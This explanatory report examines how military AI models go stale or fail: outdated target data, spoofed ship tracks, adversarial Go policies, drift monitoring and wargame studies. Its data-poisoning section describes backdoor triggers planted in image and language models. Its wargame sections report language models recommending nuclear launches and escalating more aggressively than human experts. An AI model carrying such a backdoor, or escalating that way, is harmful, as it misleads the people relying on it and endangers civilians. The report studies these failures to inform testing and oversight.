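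Alerts based only on age are less useful when most records are old. If 600 of the 1,000 records triggered such an alert and included all 10 errors, an alert would raise the chance that a record was wrong from 1% to only 1.7%. This may help explain why commanders in a hurry ignored the alerts, but it does not justify ignoring them. The United States was choosing when to begin the war, and a 1.7% chance of hitting a school is a strong reason to look at a current image.

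Palantir has since built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. No published figure shows how many it misses, which matters more than how many it catches if staff again assume that the software will warn them.

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever software it uses. UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do so and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Just Security had earlier written that a war crime would be difficult to prove without evidence of intent, but that using such old data for a fixed, visible site was hard to reconcile with the duty to verify.

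The lessons were slow to reach the people still choosing targets. Analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered such a review by early July. They also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official answered that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

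### When a supplier withholds images

In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that distributes commercial satellite images. Maxar, one of the service's suppliers, confirmed the suspension on 7 March. It was part of a wider pause in American military aid and intelligence, which the United States agreed to lift on 11 March after talks in Saudi Arabia. The interruption was short, but a political decision caused it, and no technical test of a Ukrainian model could have predicted that decision.

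Commercial images of the Middle East also became harder to obtain during the 2026 war with Iran. Such restrictions can protect troops, since an enemy may buy the same images, but they also remove an outside check on the military's own records. Journalists worked out when the Minab school had separated from the base largely from satellite images.

Losing images can make a system's counts misleading even if the model interprets every remaining image correctly. Suppose that a system counts how often it sees missile launchers at a base, and the supply drops from seven images a week to two. With the same launchers in the same places, weekly sightings fall by 71%, which could look like a withdrawal. The system has to record how many images it received as well as what it found in them, so that analysts don't mistake a drop in images for a drop in launchers.

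Delays in imagery matter more for mobile targets than for fixed ones. A two-week-old image would have been good enough to identify the Minab school, but it is almost useless for locating a launcher that moves every night. A force can therefore keep using delayed images to check fixed sites while it looks for another way to follow mobile targets.

Ukraine had other suppliers, including the Finnish company ICEYE, whose satellites use radar. But a model trained on ordinary photographs cannot switch directly to radar images, in which metal may appear bright and paint is invisible. Switching suppliers may therefore restore access to images but introduce the kind of sensor change that defeated the Air Force's missile detector. A backup supplier is immediately useful only if developers have already trained and tested a model on its images.

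### Ships that were somewhere else

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS was designed to prevent collisions, and receivers cannot check whether a message is true. A crew can switch off its transponder or enter another ship's identity, and an outsider can broadcast messages for a ship that is not there.

In June 2021, public tracking sites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa and approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, who analysed ship-tracking data for the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found false tracks for about 100 warships dating back to August 2020. He compared some of the tracks with satellite images, which showed empty water at the reported positions.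 Nobody has publicly established who created the tracks.

Interference with satellite navigation affects many more ships, because it makes transponders broadcast wrong positions even when nobody has tampered with them. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 affected ships a day in and around the Gulf. A jammed ship may appear to travel 40 nautical miles in ten minutes, a speed of 240 knots, which a simple rule can reject. The invented voyage to Sevastopol, however, was at a plausible speed, so only an independent observation could expose it.

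Either kind of error could mislead a model that learns what normal shipping looks like. Developers who retrain it on a month of heavy jamming may teach it to treat impossible jumps in position as routine, but if they discard every ship with a suspicious track, they may lose most of the traffic in the area that matters most. It is safer to keep each suspicious record, mark its position as unreliable, and look for the ship with radar or a camera.

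### Poisoned training data

The effects of false data can last longer when developers train a model on them. In data poisoning, someone deliberately inserts or alters training examples to change what a model learns. For *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a traffic-sign detector on images that included some falsely labelled stop signs with a small sticker on them. The detector still recognised ordinary stop signs but tended to classify stickered ones as speed-limit signs. A tank detector with the same flaw could pass every normal test and then miss any tank that carried a particular mark.

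Random test samples offer little protection if they come from the same poisoned collection as the training data. Testers who set aside 20% of it at random also set aside about 20% of the poisoned examples, false labels included. If the model has learned to reproduce those labels, the test counts its wrong answers as correct.

Open sources are the easiest to poison. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that many collections of internet images are lists of web addresses, some of which have expired and are for sale. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in some popular collections. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Making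 a model misread an enemy's intentions is much harder than making it produce gibberish, and classified training data are less exposed than the web. No poisoned military model is publicly known, though a successful attack would be difficult to notice and its victim would have reason to keep it secret.

Neglect can corrupt training data much as an attacker can. If developers label satellite images automatically from a target database that lists the Minab school as a naval facility, pictures of the school enter the training set with that label. A few such errors probably make little difference among thousands of correct labels. But if many old bases have become schools or clinics and the database still lists them as bases, a model may learn that playgrounds and painted walls are consistent with a military site, and it will retain that error even after someone corrects the database.

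### Can synthetic images fill the gaps?

Synthetic images can replace some of the real images that a force cannot collect or can no longer buy. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained networks only on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle and tested them on real images. Networks trained in the ordinary way did poorly on the real images, but the team reached more than 95% accuracy by varying the simulated images, changing the training method and combining several networks.

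This is good evidence that simulation can work under favourable conditions. The simulated vehicles were detailed copies of the real ones, seen from similar angles. A force rarely has such a precise model of an opponent's new launcher, and it may not know what nets or extra armour the crews will add. The real images also came from the MSTAR collection, which is an easier test than a battlefield.

Simulation can also produce variations on a known object, such as the same launcher under snow or from directly overhead, but it cannot replace current facts. A thousand synthetic pictures of Iranian bases would not show that one of them had become a school. Correcting a stale database or a false ship position requires a new observation, and training data of any kind can only help software recognise what that observation contains.

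### How far does Ukrainian footage transfer?

Large archives of real combat video are becoming available. In *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, Hale (2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI drones on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine. An even larger archive already existed in December 2024, when Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected 2 million hours.

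The number of hours overstates how much a model can learn from them, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. When a clip supplies m frames and the correlation between them is ρ, a standard approximation for the number of independent examples it contains is

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 600 frames taken over ten minutes with a correlation of 0.9, the result is about 1.1. The archive would still contain about 3 million ten-minute clips, a very large collection if they show different places and objects. Labelling is a larger obstacle. Labelling one frame per minute of video would take 500,000 hours if each frame took a minute, or a year's work for nearly 280 people. Software can do some of the labelling, but its mistakes then end up in the training labels.

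Combat footage is valuable because it contains things that staged collections lack, including smoke, damaged vehicles, shaky cameras and people trying not to be seen. Much of this should be useful in another war, as should images of Soviet-designed tanks, which many armies still use. A model that has already learned to find vehicles in poor drone video will probably need fewer examples from the new war than one trained from scratch.

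The archive is also a biased sample of the war. Crews film where they expect to find something, and heavy jamming can end a recording just when conditions become difficult. Early footage shows columns of armour, while later footage shows small groups on foot. Some objects labelled as vehicles may be decoys that nobody inspected. Developers therefore need the date, place and sensor for each clip, and a record of how its label was confirmed.

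When conditions are rare in the archive but common in the next war, developers can give those examples more weight. The usual weight for an input x under covariate shift is

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

If sandy ground appears in 0.1% of the footage but will make up half of the next theatre, each sandy example receives a weight of 500. The archive would have 500 hours of sandy footage, which could be enough for a useful start. But if p_train(x) is zero, as it presumably is for a Chinese destroyer seen from a drone boat off Taiwan, the formula has nothing to reweight, and another million hours of footage from Ukrainian fields would not change that.

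No public test shows how a model trained on the Ukrainian archive performs in another war. It is reasonable to expect only moderate results, because Maven performed poorly in the Philippines and pretraining on internet images did not close the gap between regions. A buyer could learn more from testing the model on a few hundred independently labelled images of the new theatre than from the number of hours in the training set.

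## Do planning and advisory models hold up against an opponent who fights differently?

A planning model can do very well against the opponents it trained on and badly against one who fights differently. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs stronger than any human have lost most of their games against opponents that amateurs can beat. Armed forces are also starting to use language models to draft options and assessments, but the models' advice can change when a prompt names a different country, sets a deadline or asks for reasoning in another language. Current information helps with some of these problems, but no published experiment appears to have measured a military planning model before and after its opponent changed doctrine.

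### How an agent learns its simulated enemy

Developers often train planning agents by reinforcement learning. The agent plays a simulated battle many times, receives a numerical reward for results such as targets destroyed, and adjusts itself to do more of whatever raised the reward. What it learns therefore depends on the simulation's rules, the rewards and the behaviour of the simulated enemy.

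Suppose that the agent takes action a in situation s, the enemy takes action b with probability μ(b|s), and the rules T give the probability of each next situation s′. The agent then experiences

P(s′|s, a) = Σ_b μ(b|s) T(s′|s, a, b)

The agent learns which actions work under P without having to separate the laws of physics in T from the enemy's habits in μ. A new enemy doctrine changes μ and therefore P, even if every sensor still reports the situation correctly. This is a concept shift, because the same situation now calls for a different action.

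For example, suppose an agent sends a convoy down one of two roads each night, and the enemy can ambush only one of them. The convoy gets through 95% of the time on a clear road and 40% of the time on an ambushed one. If the simulated enemy ambushes the northern road on 80% of nights, the agent learns to always go south and gets through 84% of the time. A real enemy who notices this will ambush the southern road every night, and the rate will drop to 40%. Choosing each road with equal probability would average 67.5% against any enemy, but training won't favour this because it scores worse in the simulation.

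A simulation's rules and rewards can mislead an agent in the same way. If the battle ends when a headquarters is destroyed, the agent will learn to strike headquarters, which may achieve little against small units that can keep fighting without orders.

A common remedy is self-play, in which the agent trains against copies of itself that improve as it does. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, such as choosing the road at random. Go is a good test of whether real self-play comes close to this.

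### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and is far better than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained new programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could obtain its network's evaluation of any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

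The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead at future moves). The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The researchers then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% of games against the unprotected KataGo when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

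Both adversaries lose to amateur Go players. But Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the ring attack and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's strong play against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and a copy of KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

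| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | Tricking KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
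| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The program that went through nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to attacks it had already faced, and deeper search almost stopped one of the new ones. But small variations on the ring attack kept working, although people barely noticed the differences and found each version easy to counter. Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions that both sides would misplay.

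### How far the result carries over to war

A Go program should be easier to defend against unfamiliar opponents than a military planning agent. The rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and the program can train on as many games as its owners can afford. A planning agent for war has none of these advantages, and Tseng and colleagues expect systems for open-ended tasks to be even harder to defend.

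The attacker's position is much less realistic. The adversaries played enormous numbers of games against a frozen opponent they could query at will. An enemy army sees only the plans its opponent carries out, cannot tell which of them came from software, and loses lives when its experiments fail. The software's owner can also update it between operations, and a commander can reject a strange plan. Win rates of 90% or more therefore poorly predict what an enemy would achieve.

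Keeping the software secret would help, but might not be enough. The ring attack also beat other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never trained against, so an enemy who built a similar planner might find weaknesses that both planners share. But an attack can transfer poorly, and the original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer program. An enemy may also exploit a weakness by accident. Russia moved from howitzers to mortars because of shortages, not to defeat a model.

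The Go experiments therefore show that skill against normal opponents does not guarantee skill against strange ones, but not how often an army would meet an opponent strange enough for this to matter.

In RAND's *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined whether agents that beat world experts at strategy games could command large military operations. They found that larger tasks need more data and simulation, possibly more than the US Department of Defense can supply. They also doubted that people would trust plans too large for a human to evaluate, and advised starting with narrow problems.

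One such problem is planning an aircraft's route through enemy air defences. Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) cover it in the mission-planning volume of RAND's series *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, using RAND's own simulation software to compare reinforcement learning with operations research, the traditional mathematics of optimisation. The learned planner typically did worse, but it could respond better when the environment changed, because an optimised route solves only the problem as it stood at the start. RAND recommends using learned planners to suggest an immediate reaction to a sudden threat while operators work out a better plan by their usual methods.

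This advantage is real but limited to the kinds of surprise that the simulation contained. An agent that met many missile batteries in unexpected places during training can handle another one. But a crew that keeps its radar off until the aircraft has passed may be following a rule that was never in the simulation, in which case the agent has learned nothing about it.

### What a language model knows about an enemy

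A language model learns about war mostly from text such as field manuals, histories and news reports, and its built-in knowledge ends where its training data end. A model trained on text up to early 2022 could describe Russia's battalion tactical groups, but not the infiltration by groups of two to five soldiers that later replaced many armoured assaults. Published text also covers official doctrine and famous crises in far more detail than what an army started doing last month.

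Staff may use such a model to play the enemy as well as advise their own side. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the US Air Force's studies and analysis division, said on 30 November 2026 that the service plans to use the same AI tools for both sides in its wargames. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that a 2025 request to industry called for AI agents to represent "every entity" in a game. Niewood also warned that "adversaries may think differently than we do".

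An early experiment suggests that language models are poor at simulating opponents who fight differently. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models are now old, but if a newer one has the same fault, using it on both sides would recreate the problem with self-play, because staff would test their plans against an enemy that reasons much as the planner does.

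### Changing the country or the deadline

Strategic questions seldom have a known right answer, so most experiments measure whether a model's advice changes when the prompt does. Some prompt changes should affect the advice, because a country with a strong navy, for example, has options that a landlocked one lacks.

For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then swapped the countries to produce 66,473 questions. The seven models they tested often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models acted most aggressively when they played the United States.

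The researchers do not claim to know which advice was right, and some of the difference may reflect how these countries have behaved. Still, a staff that used such a model to play China could prepare for an opponent more cautious than the real one.

Deadlines had a larger effect in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. Three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's. Against the other models, Claude's win rate fell from 100% in games without a deadline to 33% in games with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%.

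These percentages come from very few games. The published totals imply that Claude won 6 of 6 open-ended games but only 2 of 6 with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of 4 open-ended games and 6 of 8 with a deadline. For either model, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time. The crises also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause. The results may still matter greatly for testing, because GPT-5.2 looked passive in open-ended crises. Testers who used only those would not have learned how it behaves under time pressure, which an opponent can create with an ultimatum.

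### Changing only the words

Other changes should not affect a model's advice, so they are stronger evidence of a fault when they do. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same invented crisis in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advises Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta. It chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch that guarantees victory without retaliation. Each model answered 30 times for each language and scenario.

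| Share of runs ending in a launch | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither side ahead | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alpha sure to win anyway | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, Alpha sure to win anyway | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Alpha sure to win anyway | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Switching to Japanese cut launches sharply for the Claude models and Gemini Pro, while French and Portuguese raised Gemini Pro's launch rate to 100%. The other five models launched in most runs in every language. Their advice was more consistent but hardly better, since it included destroying a country that Alpha had already beaten.

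A single added instruction also had a large effect. In the scenario that Alpha was sure to win, Claude Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent told it to write all its analysis in English, although the prompt was already in English. When Touchent kept the English prompt but told it to write the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

The setting was artificial. The prompt described an academic game in which the model's leaders expected it to win, and made no mention of civilians. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what a model would advise a real government, but they show that irrelevant wording can reverse its advice.

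In another test, reported in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing border disputes and diplomatic crises chose to escalate in only 1 of more than 700 decisions. When a similar gamble was presented as a choice of strategy for a sports team facing a loss, the models took the risky option 85.6% of the time. A single score for how "escalatory" a model is would therefore depend heavily on how the testers wrote the questions.

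Newer models have the same problem. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a crisis scenario over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and stressing legal norms strongly reduced escalation. Chinese models also behaved differently from Western ones. Emphasising coercion could legitimately change the advice, so this is weaker evidence of a fault than Touchent's translations. But officers who describe the same crisis in different terms could receive different recommendations, and rerunning the prompt may not show which one to trust. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rerunning a crisis prompt changed the decision.

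### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has tested planning tools against people in a series of experiments called DASH. In DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, the task was to match aircraft and weapons to given targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times as many per minute. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said some of the AI plans were not viable.

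The errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the general's example of a tool that picked a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for the cloudy weather. He partly blamed the schedule, which gave developers only two weeks to build their tools.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more positive. It describes accuracy as "on par" with people's and reports that, in one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both accounts could be right if human plans also contained errors.

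Checking the plans uses up much of the time that the tools save. Suppose that 70% of plans are valid and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Finding one good plan takes about three minutes on average, which is still much faster than writing one. Checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. That is some 300 per problem, and checking the solutions to just one problem would take about ten hours.

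The tool failed to account for the change to cloudy weather. None of these accounts describes an enemy who changed tactics, so DASH-2 does not show how the tools would cope with one.

### Would current intelligence solve the problem?

Developers can reply that a modern language model can use information it did not learn in training. With retrieval, software searches a store of recent documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. A report on Russian infiltration tactics could then influence a plan within minutes, without retraining the model.

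The best public evidence for this reply is the DASH-3 experiment of September 2025. Military staff from three countries and several AI tools received about 20 pages on an unfamiliar scenario, including the commander's intent and the performance of various weapons. Evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said people forgot parts of the briefing and the computer did not. If the briefing describes an enemy's new methods, a good tool may therefore use that information more reliably than a human planner.

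The conditions favoured the software. The 97% belongs to the best of several tools, and its developers had already translated the narratives and cleaned up every spreadsheet. The organisers had deliberately taken the human staff outside their normal training. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the military's own account, adds that people introduced weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. A follow-up experiment in May 2026 again produced faster decisions, but *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reported in July that the data were still being analysed.

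Retrieval also does not fix some faults. Touchent's prompt already contained every fact the model needed, and the advice still changed with the language. More documents would not have corrected that and would have given the model more wording to react to.

Agents that run their own searches are also harder to test. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will continuously scan intelligence systems and offer options to commanders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that such agents choose their own sources and may keep a memory of past work. An agent can therefore change within weeks of being tested, even if nobody has updated it.

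Finally, retrieval can supply only what somebody has already found out. The DASH-3 briefing was ready before the exercise began, whereas Ukrainian analysts needed months to decode one set of Russian artillery orders. During such a delay, a planner with access to every report would still plan against the enemy's old methods. It might be more confident than a planner without retrieval, because many of the reports it found would agree with each other.

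## Can anyone tell from the data that a validation has expired?

The data can show that a validation has expired, but only for some kinds of change. Tests on time-stamped data can predict how fast a model ages, and comparing new inputs with old ones can show that the inputs have changed. But only ground truth can reveal a concept shift, such as an enemy's switch to decoys that copy an armed drone's radar signature.

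### Estimating a shelf life

A model's shelf life is how long it meets its required performance without retraining. Steier and colleagues, who studied network intrusion detection and malware identification, recommend estimating it with dataset segmentation tests, in which developers split their data by date, train a model on one period and test it on later ones. The decay rate is how fast performance falls. A random split would hide the decline, because the model would train on examples from the same months as the test data.

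A later period can also be harder for reasons unrelated to the model's age. *Drift Happens* (2026), a comparison of how different neural networks age, therefore plots accuracy against the lag between the end of training and the test, using several training cutoffs so that each point on the curve covers more than one test period. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors, also includes a comparison in which training and test data come from the same year, which shows how hard that year is for a fresh model.

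To get from test results to a shelf life, developers fit a curve. A simple one assumes that accuracy A starts at A₀ and decays at rate k towards a floor F:

A(t) = F + (A₀ − F) e^(−kt)

Suppose a model must distinguish two equally common classes. Guessing would score 50%, so the floor F is 50%. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in three months, the margin above the floor shrinks from 40 points to 30, and k = ln(40/30)/3, or about 0.096 a month. At that rate, the margin halves and accuracy reaches 70% after ln 2 / 0.096, or about 7.2 months from the start.

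A straight line through the same two measurements reaches 70% after six months, and two measurements can't show which shape is right. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), a study of language models on text from different periods, found that most declines looked linear. Sampling error can matter more than the choice of curve. If the developers measured the 80% on 400 images, the margin of error is about four points. A true value of 84% would give a shelf life of 12.8 months, and 76% would give 4.8 months.

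Real malware detectors lose accuracy at a measurable rate. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) split ten years of network traffic by date and found that anomaly detectors did worse the further the test years were from the training years. In *Moirae* (2026), an Android malware detector trained on samples from 2011 to 2016 was 92.5% accurate on samples from 2017 and 61.5% accurate on those from 2021. A straight line between those two results falls below 70% 2.9 years after the 2017 test, and an exponential curve that levels off at 50% does so after 2.3 years.

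The choice of measure also affects the answer. *Moirae* presents its own detector, which needs no training on dated samples. In 2021 the detector's accuracy was still about 91%, but its recall had fallen to about 77%. If its users needed 80% recall, the detector was no longer adequate, and they could not have known this from its accuracy alone.

Steier and colleagues also point out that when only recent data are useful, developers have less to train on, which limits performance. An army that gets only a few dozen usable images of a new vehicle in a year may not be able to measure a decay rate.

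### When an opponent changes suddenly

A fitted curve predicts well only if future changes resemble past ones. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose recall showed no steady decline over nine months at a fixed detection threshold. When the researchers applied thresholds set on the original data to malware from a different source and period, the detector missed about half of it. The nine-month result may overstate the detector's stability, because the malware was older than the AI models inside the detector, which could have learned about it in training. Still, a decay rate estimated from those nine months would have been close to zero, so it would not have predicted the loss at the new source.

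An enemy's new disguise can have the same effect. In the worked example, the curve predicts 77% accuracy after four months. Suppose the enemy then repaints half its vehicles, and the model is right about only 30% of the repainted ones. Accuracy drops to 54% at once, three months before the shelf life was due to end. Accuracy can even fall below the floor, because a disguise can make the model wrong more often than guessing, which would be right half the time.

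If sudden changes arrive at random, once every six months on average, the chance that none arrives within t months is e^(−t/6). For a shelf life of 7.2 months, that chance is 30%. Real changes are less random, because an enemy has the strongest reason to change its vehicles just after a model starts to find them. A shelf life estimated from past data is therefore best treated as a maximum. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, calls for revalidation either periodically or in response to events.

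### Comparing new inputs with old ones

According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), abrupt changes are easier to detect than gradual or recurring ones. Methods that track performance need correct labels, which malware analysts usually lack, so the paper concentrates on methods that compare distributions of data. Steier and colleagues recommend one of the best known, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a single feature, such as the brightness of the vehicles in a set of images, it works as follows:

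1. Take 200 brightness values from the validation images and 200 from recent images.
2. For every brightness level x, calculate the share of values at or below x in each sample. Call these shares F_old(x) and F_new(x).
3. Find the largest gap between them, D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.
4. Compare D with a threshold. For samples of n and m values, the 5% threshold is approximately 1.36 √((n + m)/(nm)), which here is 0.136.

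If 60% of the old vehicles but only 42% of the new ones are at or below some brightness level, D is at least 0.18. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time, so the test indicates a shift.

The test measures whether a difference is likely to be real, not whether it does any harm. With 20,000 values in each sample, the threshold falls to 0.0136, and the difference caused by a slightly cloudier week can exceed it. The test also assumes that the values are independent, but values from consecutive frames of one drone flight are not. They can differ sharply from the old sample just because the drone flew over a different village.

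The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. If a share s of the vehicles changes and the rest stay the same, the underlying gap cannot exceed s. If an enemy repainted one truck in ten, a test with 200 values in each sample would usually miss the change, however strange the paint. Larger samples help. Testing trucks separately also helps, but only if the model still recognises the repainted ones as trucks.

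Most monitors track many features, which makes false alarms more likely. With 40 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 87%. The usual correction divides the 5% among the features, which raises the alarm threshold for each from 0.136 to 0.192, so the monitor misses more small changes.

VentureBeat's *Five signs data drift is already undermining your security models* also recommends the population stability index, which measures how far a distribution has moved. If p_i and q_i are the old and new shares of the data in category i, the index is

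Σ_i (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i)

If night images rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the index is about 0.20. Many users treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift, but that threshold is a convention, and the index does not measure the model's accuracy at night.

Both methods usually examine one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features relate. In VentureBeat's example, traffic volume and packet size on a network normally rise and fall together, and if they stop doing so, an intruder may be secretly sending data out. Each feature's distribution could stay the same while this happened, so a monitor has to test features jointly to detect it, which requires more data.

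### Flagging single unfamiliar inputs

Drift tests need a batch of inputs, but out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how much it differs from the training data, so it can warn a user about a single image. Hodge and colleagues describe using such a detector as a monitor that runs alongside the model. They list causes of shift such as blurred cameras, heavier fog than the designers expected, and software that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit.

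The simplest detectors flag inputs on which the model has low confidence. Others measure how far an input is from the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation, or estimate how probable the input would be under the training data. *SAFE-NID* (Matejek, Gehani and colleagues, 2025) uses a network called a normalizing flow to estimate this probability in an intrusion detector. Some of its co-authors are from the Army Cyber Institute and the Department of Defense.

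Public image benchmarks report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows approximate results from OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark, for models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The last column converts each AUROC into the share of unfamiliar images flagged when the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, assuming the scores for both groups follow bell curves with equal spread.

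| Method | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Similar to training categories | 76% | 26% |
| Low confidence | Clearly different | 85% | 43% |
| ASH, a stronger method | Similar to training categories | 78% | 29% |
| ASH, a stronger method | Clearly different | 96% | 80% |

Later methods score somewhat higher. But the gap between the two kinds of image matters for military use, because a known truck in new paint or a new version of a known launcher resembles the training data more than an unrelated object does.

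At a 26% detection rate, individual warnings would be of little use. Suppose a force processes 10,000 vehicle images a day, of which 100 show a new disguise. The detector would flag 26 of those and 495 ordinary images, so only one flagged image in 20 would show the disguise. The total number of flags is more informative. The detector would flag about 500 images a day without the disguise, and the disguise would add about 210 flags over ten days, roughly three times the normal variation. An increase in flags can reveal that something has changed before anyone knows which images are affected, provided the weather and the mix of vehicles have stayed the same.

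### A decoy that looks like the real thing

Input monitors have a reasonable chance of detecting the striped trucks that Russia used in 2026, because the paint changes the image. They can't detect a pure concept shift, which leaves the input distribution p(x) unchanged. Any statistic calculated from the inputs alone has the same distribution before and after such a shift, so an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate still sounds 5% of the time. More input data or a better algorithm cannot improve on this.

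Decoys can leave indirect traces in the data. If an enemy adds 100 decoys to a raid of 100 armed drones, the number of tracks doubles, and a monitor that counts tracks will detect the increase. But the count does not show whether the extra drones are armed. If decoys replace armed drones one for one, the count stays the same.

In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, a network security study, researchers withheld one type of attack at a time from a detector's training. The results indicate that performance fell substantially on the type hardest to separate from harmless traffic, not on the one most unlike the other attacks. The inputs a novelty detector would flag most easily are thus not necessarily the ones the model handles worst.

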